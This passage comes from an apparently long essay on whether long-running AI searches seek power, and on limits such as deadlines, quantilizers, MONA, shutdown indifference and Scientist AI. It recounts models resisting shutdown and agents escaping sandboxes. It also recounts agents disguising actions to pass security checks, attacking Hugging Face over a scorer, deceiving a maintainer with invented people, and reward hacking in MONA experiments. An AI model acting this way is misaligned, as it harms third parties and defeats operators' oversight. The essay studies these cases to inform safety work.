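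Another objection is to counting options. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as shutdown, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The best reply is to reason from a particular goal instead of counting states. A machine searching for a proof won't find one in Dreamland or after shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid both. That reply works for a known goal, but it gives up the claim that most goals lead to the same behaviour.

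Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling goals doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. Most ways of shuffling his own values would have him robbing old ladies, but his upbringing shaped the values he has, just as training shapes an AI system's. I think this means the theorem can't be read as giving the probability that a trained system will seek power. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the point, noting that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking.

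*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that does take training into account. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and then put it in a new situation. The theorem explicitly requires the agent to be patient, with a high enough γ. Under that condition, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. With many such states, most of the equally likely reward functions favour staying on.

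Thorstad rejects the assumption that those goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. AI systems also carry lessons over to new situations, though not perfectly. But a chance to cause a catastrophe may differ from anything in training far more than an albino snake differs from a garden snake. This is a reason to worry about unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't justify treating every goal as equally likely.

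Thorstad argues that evidence of current systems resisting shutdown also falls short of showing that they would cause a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions asked them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Some models do therefore resist shutdown when a task is unfinished, but none of those tested had to choose between completing its task and avoiding a catastrophe.

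### Does training over a week teach only short-term aims?

In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Turner's co-authors, questioned whether current training would produce a patient agent. According to a summary by the host, Wiblin, the longest tasks developers currently use for reinforcement learning last about a week. Shah therefore expects models to learn to pursue quick rewards. Convergent power-seeking would require much more ambitious and distant goals. Shah considers the danger plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't expect it by default.

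Training rewards behaviour within the training period, and many goals can produce the same behaviour there. A model with the goal of solving as many problems as possible this week may act just like one with the goal of solving as many as possible ever. The model with the long-term goal could even do slightly better in training, perhaps because its goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for the work. Developers might also encourage long-term goals deliberately by using short-term feedback to select models that are good at long projects. Neither possibility shows that long-term goals are likely, so Shah's argument still holds as a claim about what to expect by default, though not as a guarantee.

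A computer can also do a lot in a week. At one action a second, it would take 604,800 actions. If it could acquire extra computers within an hour, it could benefit from them for almost the whole week, so even short-term aims might lead it to take resources without permission. But it would gain nothing within the week from a takeover that needed several years.

The argument also depends on training staying short. OpenAI has described a model that may act over days or even weeks, but that doesn't mean it was trained over periods that long. Developers who want an AI system to cure ageing have a reason to reward it for results that take years. If they found a practical way to do that, Shah's reason for expecting short-term aims would no longer apply.

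## What have long-running AI searches done so far?

AI systems that work on a hard problem for hours or days have solved long-standing mathematical problems. Some have also broken out of their test environments and attacked other people's computers. Nothing they did came close to a catastrophe. But Minsky's machine was imaginary, and these cases are some of the first evidence of what real AI systems do when they get stuck.

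The real system most like his machine is the unreleased OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI designed it to work on its own for very long periods, and it acted outside its instructions in other tasks.

### The conjecture and its disproof

The unit distance problem is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A straight row with unit gaps gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit gaps gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives roughly *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so the best possible exponent would also approach 1.

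For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) reports that Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014. A much smaller fixed δ would also have disproved the conjecture, because Erdős expected δ to shrink to zero as *n* grows.

His grid corresponds to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with larger number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof, which they verified themselves. They note that the model produced the original mathematics "in one shot", before people used another AI tool to improve the presentation.

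The conjecture had been open for almost 80 years, and the model disproved it by combining ideas that number theorists already had. Most experts believed the conjecture, which may be why nobody had followed this approach to the end. By the earlier threshold, *T* was so short that gathering computers first would have wasted time. But a machine can't predict that, and after almost 80 years the problem looked like it would take a very long time.

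### What the same model did in other tasks

The failures emerged during limited internal use of the model at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach.

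In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model, using a public contest as the benchmark, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions ask for public posting, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result. OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. The harm was trivial, but pausing the model afterwards would not have contained a more dangerous discovery either.

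In another task, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions to get past the check. It was open about this in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approves or blocks single actions can miss what a long series of them leads to.

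OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A patient agent may decide to break an instruction for the sake of a later reward, but a model that has forgotten the instruction can break it without deciding to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting an instruction at each step. The chance that it has forgotten is 63% after 1,000 steps and nearly 100% after 10,000. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember kept it following instructions through longer runs, so forgetting may be easier to fix than an incentive to disobey.

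OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

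The developer is describing its own model here and gives no number for "considerably more". The "low severity" was also partly luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators worked out that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of those agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI doesn't connect with the unit distance result.

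The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but some improvised a message board to communicate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

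The agents used login credentials left exposed on the internet. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 13 to 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert led to their discovery. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

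METR found that the agents seemed to have gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, as early reports had suggested. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general method for producing the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check *how* an agent had got its flag, so they looked for other people's test runs that might show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack didn't raise their scores. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, they kept going because they couldn't be sure that they had succeeded.

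#### Did the agents want power?

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might help the whole group. The theorem-proving machine has the same kind of instrumental goals, and the agents harmed other people in pursuing them. But where the records show what the agents ultimately wanted, it was to pass a test or help other agents pass it. METR found that when agents discussed tampering with the records of their actions, they were always trying to fool the scorer, never people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

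So the attack is evidence that an agent with a short-term aim will take access that nobody gave it, which Shah's argument about week-long training doesn't rule out. It isn't evidence that the agents wanted to rule anyone. METR's findings can't settle how far the agents would have gone, because OpenAI's terms for the investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

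Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain the agents' behaviour either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent hesitated, writing that it should not harm real infrastructure, but took it as permission when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused throughout and left.

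Minsky's story has a single machine with a single goal, so it has no counterpart to this group of agents. METR thinks the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, even if it ran for a very long time. The number of agents and their contact with one another may therefore have mattered more than how long each one ran.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read most of the transcripts with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could redact its private information. But METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

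#### What the people contributed

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

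In this case, the hazards from the searcher and its creators multiplied each other, rather than adding up as they do in the race model. Persistent agents with good safeguards would probably have done little damage, and so would agents that gave up easily, even with careless staff.

### The UK institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

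In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior".

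The test conditions were unusually permissive. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave real people alone. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe no solution existed within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

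The choice of model evidently made a large difference. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models combined.

Treating 10 runs in 122 as a hazard rate would be a mistake, because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Calculating a rate per hour would also require the total number of hours, including the uneventful ones, and the rate would apply only to these models with their filters off. OpenAI's description of its long-running model doesn't include the number of hours or sessions either. These cases are therefore not enough to estimate the searcher's share of *h*, and they are even less useful for estimating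 the chance of a catastrophe, which none of them approached.

### What the searches have found

The mathematical results are considerable, and more appeared after July. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes solutions to or substantial progress on ten more open problems. The company put the computing needed to find all ten at about $2,000, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, followed in September, and a collection of 722 manuscripts followed in October.

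| Result | Size of the search | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | A single attempt by one model | Mathematicians verified it and published their own version |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Formal proof exists; mathematicians believe it is correct |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Mostly one agent and one prompt per result | Less than half of the main results have a formal proof; three manuscripts withdrawn |

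The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI's AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

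If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of work in less than four days. Humanity faced only four days of unrelated hazards during the search, but if the danger from the searcher grows with the work it does, the search carried about 100 years' worth of that danger.

A correct proof may also be less than people wanted. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several mathematicians who have found the 166-page proof very hard to learn from, including James Maynard, who said it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from it. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, was more positive about that one, giving a "moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught them anything new. If the purpose of a search is human understanding, people must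 still come to understand the proof after it is found, which leaves more time for a catastrophe to happen first.

The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. Most of them therefore didn't need a very long search.

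The collection's reliability is uneven. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

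One of the manuscripts concerns the problem in Minsky's example, Riemann's hypothesis. It claims that the function in the hypothesis has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the full hypothesis but would be a major result. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed it. Whether or not the proof is correct, an AI system has now worked on a version of the problem in Minsky's story. The complaints about the release concern errors, poor writing and the burden on reviewers.

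Long-running AI searches have also led to a break-in at one company, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems and an attempt to deceive software maintainers. The mathematical results did not depend on these incidents. The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, which measured skill at breaking into systems, and OpenAI has reported no misconduct in the run that produced the unit distance proof.

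### Were the tests at fault?

Much of the evidence supports a less alarming explanation, that the trouble came from faults in training and testing that developers can fix. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and training then reinforced them. It believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. When it repeated the ExploitGym tests, using the software and instructions from its public products could reduce the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

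OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some had no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says that the agents behind the attack had used an exceptional amount of reasoning effort, but the length of their searches may not have caused the misconduct. An agent with an impossible task runs for a long time because it can't finish, and it exhausts the legitimate methods for the same reason.

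The October manuscripts support the same conclusion. The model failed to solve thousands of very hard problems, most of the 4,000 it tried, and nobody has reported that it broke into anything as a result. This is evidence against the idea that any searcher with a hard enough problem will turn to forbidden means, but it is weak evidence, because the typical attempt was short and OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results.

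Faulty tests can't account for everything, however. The long-running model got around restrictions during internal use at OpenAI, and Mythos 5 came from a different developer. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Different faults at different companies produced much the same behaviour, in which a model met an obstacle, kept going and used means that its operators would have forbidden. Bad training could also lead a searcher to give too little weight to human interests. The less alarming reading is therefore consistent with the fourth premise of the theorem-proving argument and explains how that premise might come true.

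Repairing the tests would help least with the most important searches. Developers can remove broken tasks from a benchmark, but nobody can do that for ageing or the Riemann hypothesis, because whether a solution is within reach is part of what the search is meant to establish. A searcher working on an open problem may spend years like those ExploitGym agents, knowing of no legitimate method left to try but having no proof that none exists. OpenAI has begun to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For real research, training would also have to produce a model that keeps trying for years without ever treating its lack of progress as a reason to break the rules.

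## Can the search be limited without losing the result?

A limit on the searcher barely hinders the search if it only removes something the search doesn't need. Finding a proof takes computing time but no access to the physical world, so operators can cut off that access and still get their proof. But developing a treatment for ageing takes decades of experiments, so a searcher that can't arrange experiments is unlikely to find a treatment by itself.

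Monitors like the ones OpenAI added to its long-running model track the searcher's actions without changing the searcher itself. Other designs change its goal, its training, or whether it acts at all.

The race model gives a rough estimate of how much a limit can slow the search and still be worth having. In the earlier example, the result arrives at 5% a year and the hazard is 0.5%, so the odds are 10 to 1 that the result comes first. Suppose a limit removes the searcher's whole share of the hazard, 0.2%, and leaves 0.3%. The odds stay at 10 to 1 if the limit also lowers the yearly chance of success to 3%, a 40% reduction, so the limit is worth having only if the reduction is smaller than that. A stricter limit would expose humanity to the other hazards for so long that it would lose more than it gained. A more dangerous searcher justifies a stricter limit. If its share of the hazard were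 2% a year instead of 0.2%, a limit that removed it could reduce the yearly chance of success by up to 87% before doing more harm than good.

### Deadlines and caps

The simplest limit is to give the searcher a fixed amount of time or computation and then switch it off. A short enough deadline removes the reason for a slow takeover, but it also excludes every result that takes longer to find. At the rate Bergal found for famous conjectures, a ten-year search has about a 6% chance of success.

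If the rates are constant, a deadline doesn't improve the odds of success against catastrophe. Suppose a search has a 0.6% chance each year of producing the result and a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe, ignoring unrelated hazards. If it runs until one or the other happens, it has a 67% chance of success and a 33% chance of catastrophe. If the operators stop it after ten years, the chances are 5.7% and 2.9%. Both have fallen by more than nine tenths, so the odds are still two to one in favor of success.

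A deadline works better if the hazard grows as the search continues. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that it can, since most of the agents' discussion on the message board was about tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Stopping work on those tasks early would probably have lost few solutions. But on an open problem, nobody can tell a hopeless search from a slow one, so a deadline will end some searches that were about to succeed.

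How much a cap on computing would limit the results depends on how fast the work grows as the problem grows. If every extra step in a proof doubles the work, even a severe cap shortens the longest proof within reach by only a few steps. Most of the results in OpenAI's October collection needed little computing, so a fairly tight cap would still have allowed them. The Navier–Stokes proof took far more, and a cap at a hundredth of what it used might well have prevented it.

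A cap can also give the searcher a reason to break it. A machine whose only goal is to find a proof, and which could find it in one year on the laboratory's computers, would gain nothing from a five-year effort to gather more computers. If the operators restrict it to a tenth of those it has, the proof takes ten years, and the machine would finish sooner by spending five years getting around the cap.

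### Targets that are good enough

Designers could set a lower goal instead of limiting the machine's means. A *satisficing* machine accepts any plan that meets a set standard, without looking for the best one. If the standard were a 95% chance of success, the machine wouldn't need to turn the planet into computers to raise that chance further.

Bostrom argued that a machine with a limited goal might still choose an extreme plan. If the goal is to be at least 95% likely to have made a million paperclips, an extreme plan that makes this 99.9% likely also meets it. The goal doesn't favour a modest plan, so the choice may depend on which plan the machine finds first.

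For an open problem, 95% is also a high target. At Bergal's rate, a conjecture has a 95% chance of being resolved only after about 500 years. If ordinary research can't reach the target in the time available, only extraordinary plans can meet it. Lowering the target to 20% would shorten the wait to about 38 years, but to choose a sensible target the operators would need to know how hard the problem is, which they mostly learn by searching.

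A further objection is that a satisficing machine might build a second machine that maximises, since that is a very effective way to meet a standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, describes this objection in *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor.

### Choosing at random from the better ordinary plans

Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*. It starts with a list of actions, each weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal, keeps the best fraction *f*, and picks one at random according to the original weights. With *f* = 1 it imitates people, and as *f* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser that chooses the best action on the list.

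Discarding the rest of the list makes each remaining action at most 1/*f* times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*f* times the harm people would cause by choosing as they usually do. That limit is 10 times the ordinary harm for *f* = 0.1 and 100 times for *f* = 0.01. Designers don't have to list the harms in advance. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. People hardly ever do this, so the quantilizer will hardly ever do it, even if its designers forgot to forbid it.

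The same arithmetic limits the chance of success. If people's ordinary plans would prove a theorem with probability *p*, a quantilizer can prove it with probability at most *p*/*f*. In an invented example, ordinary plans might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the proof and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Fraction kept | Chance of a proof, at most | Chance of catastrophe, at most |
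|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.02% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |

The operators must accept a bound on harm 5,000 times the ordinary level to have even a one-in-two chance of success. The actual harm may be far lower, but a bound that high guarantees little. A quantilizer is much better suited to work that people already do fairly well than to a search for a result nobody has achieved.

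Another problem is that a long search consists of many choices in a row, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe takes ten particular steps, and the machine chooses each step from the best 10%. Each step can be 10 times as likely as it would be for a person, so the whole sequence can be 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely. The machine could avoid this by choosing one complete plan at the start, but then somebody would have to work out how likely people are to adopt each possible thirty-year plan.

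MIRI suggests that a quantilizer may avoid handing its task to a maximiser if this is classed as bizarre in the list of ordinary actions. That was reasonable to expect in 2015. By October 2026 OpenAI had handed about 4,000 open problems to a single model, and a list based on what researchers now do would include such delegation.

### Planning one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward an agent for what its actions eventually lead to. Training then strengthens any early step that made a later reward possible, even if no human understood that step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop later rewards from strengthening earlier steps. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, expects week-long training to teach mostly short-term aims.

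MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent's reward for a step is what it earns immediately plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Later events don't change the reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. The agent can still learn to carry out long projects, but its foresight comes from the overseer. Training would reward it for acquiring more computers only if the overseer thought this was a good idea.

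The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps, none sufficient alone, to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training in three small experiments.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

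In another experiment, the same kind of model decided on invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. It scored higher than a model could without using nationality, and it almost never triggered the penalty. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality in the application didn't affect its decisions.

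The penalty may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The last experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to look many moves ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even when the judgements were very inaccurate, there was still a planning length that gave good results without cheating.

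#### What MONA gives up

The overseer has to judge a step by how promising it looks. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the outcome, the hidden signals returned. Because approval can't depend on the outcome, the agent can't learn from success that nobody foresaw. They give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder and that MONA would probably not have taught it.

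For example, most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, so an overseer who had to approve each line of reasoning might have discouraged a disproof from the start. But the model produced its argument in a single attempt. If the whole attempt counts as one step, and the reward depends on whether the proof is correct, using MONA would not lose the result.

Larger steps are more dangerous, however, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage. They don't know how small that is for a very capable searcher.

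They also thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of January 2025, because developers could still notice and correct those systems' mistakes. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after a training run had reinforced attempts to probe the systems around a test. An overseer who saw such a probe could have given it a low score, even if it later produced a flag. We don't know whether MONA would work at that scale, because the experiments with language models had only two steps each.

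### Agents that don't mind when they stop

MONA makes an agent indifferent to later rewards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to make agents indifferent only to how long they run. Thorstad explains the theorem behind this idea, which Thornley published in 2024. The theorem makes six assumptions about how an agent chooses, including that it cares only about the consequences of tampering with its shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under those assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

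Thornley's proposed solution is an agent with no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. If two runs have the same length, it prefers the one with better results. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave like this in small grids where they collected coins and could press a button to extend the game. The agents came close to the maximum both in how evenly they varied the length of their games and in how many of the available coins they collected for the length they chose.

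Thorstad objects that this imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose a searcher could finish one proof in a short run or a hundred in a long one. The indifferent agent chooses each length half the time and averages about 50 proofs, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long run. If only the longest of ten possible runs can reach the result, the indifferent agent succeeds at most one time in ten.

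Limiting the search loses less if people control the length of the run. In the grids, the agent could extend the game. A laboratory could instead keep its searcher running for thirty years by not pressing the button, and the searcher would do its best in whatever time it had. But it would have no reason of its own to replace a failing power supply in year 12, so people would have to do that too.

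Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. His dog would rather keep what it picks up on walks, but drops it when told. Similarly, an AI system might prefer in general to keep running but still stop on request, either because it respects what people want or because it takes the request as a sign that continuing would be dangerous. This works if the system cares enough about people, which the theorem-proving machine does not.

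Even a perfectly indifferent agent could be dangerous while it runs. Over a run of fixed length, it still prefers more proofs to fewer, so it can have the same reason as any other searcher to seize computers. The design helps people stop the agent if they notice the trouble in time.

### A system that explains but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a non-agentic system meant to provide much of the benefit of an agent. Several of them had also supported the proposed ban on capable long-term planning agents.

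The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. The system has no goals in the world and no memory from one question to the next. It is trained to explain a fixed set of data, so changing the world wouldn't improve its score. Each question should have only one correct probability, so the system couldn't choose an answer for its effects.

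The obvious difficulty is running experiments, which Bengio and colleagues would leave to people. The system would suggest the experiments that should reduce its uncertainty most, and a second copy of it would screen them for danger. People would then carry them out and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. For example, if the system considers two theories of ageing equally likely, an experiment for which both predict the same result won't help it choose between them. But if one theory gives a result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, observing that result raises the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%.

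This cycle closely resembles one that Bengio and colleagues warn about, in which a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve some goal, acting on the answers and reporting what happened. They add that asking for a plan of action could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals. The research cycle is safe partly because of the question asked. "Which experiment would best separate these theories?" gives the system no reason to recommend seizing a laboratory, whereas "How do we cure ageing soonest?" might. But a cure eventually requires somebody to ask questions more like the second, about which drug to make and whom to give it to. After thousands of rounds, the staff may also approve suggestions they no longer understand, and their control over the experiments would then protect them less.

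The proposal is a research plan. Many of its safety claims assume the system has enough computing power to find the correct probabilities, but a real system would only approximate them. Its designers acknowledge that it wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse, such as someone asking it to design a weapon.

### What a proof checker can certify

Mathematical searches have a safeguard that most other searches lack. With a proof checker such as Lean, people can accept a theorem without trusting the machine that proved it or even understanding the argument, though they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. The checker makes it much easier to isolate the machine, because only the proof needs to leave the sealed computer, and the checker rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are.

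The checker verifies only the answer, so it will accept a proof whether the machine found it on the laboratory's own computers or on a million stolen ones. OpenAI's scorer for ExploitGym also checked only the answer. Adding a check on the method isn't a simple fix, since the agents went to Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed such a check existed.

AlphaGo's surprising move was good partly because Go has an exact rule for who wins. A proof checker gives mathematics an equally exact rule for what counts as a proof, so operators have little to fear from a strange argument. But they do have to worry about the searcher's conduct, which the rule doesn't cover. That omission is nearly harmless if the searcher can only write lines of a proof, but it may not be if the searcher has internet access.

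### Which goals survive which limits

| Limit | Hard theorem | Treatment for ageing | What humanity ought to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline or cap | Cheap proofs survive | A cap on computing may cost little, a short deadline nearly everything | People may settle on an answer too early |
| Quantilizer | Weak if nobody has come close | Suits improvements to known methods | Stays close to how people already reason |
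| MONA | Survives if a whole attempt is one step | Survives if experts can judge each experiment | The overseer needs part of the answer already |
| Indifference to running time | Survives if people control the length of the run | Survives if people also keep it running | Survives if people control the length of the run |
| Scientist AI | Survives, since a proof needs no action | Survives if people do the experiments | Can lay out arguments, but data may not settle them |

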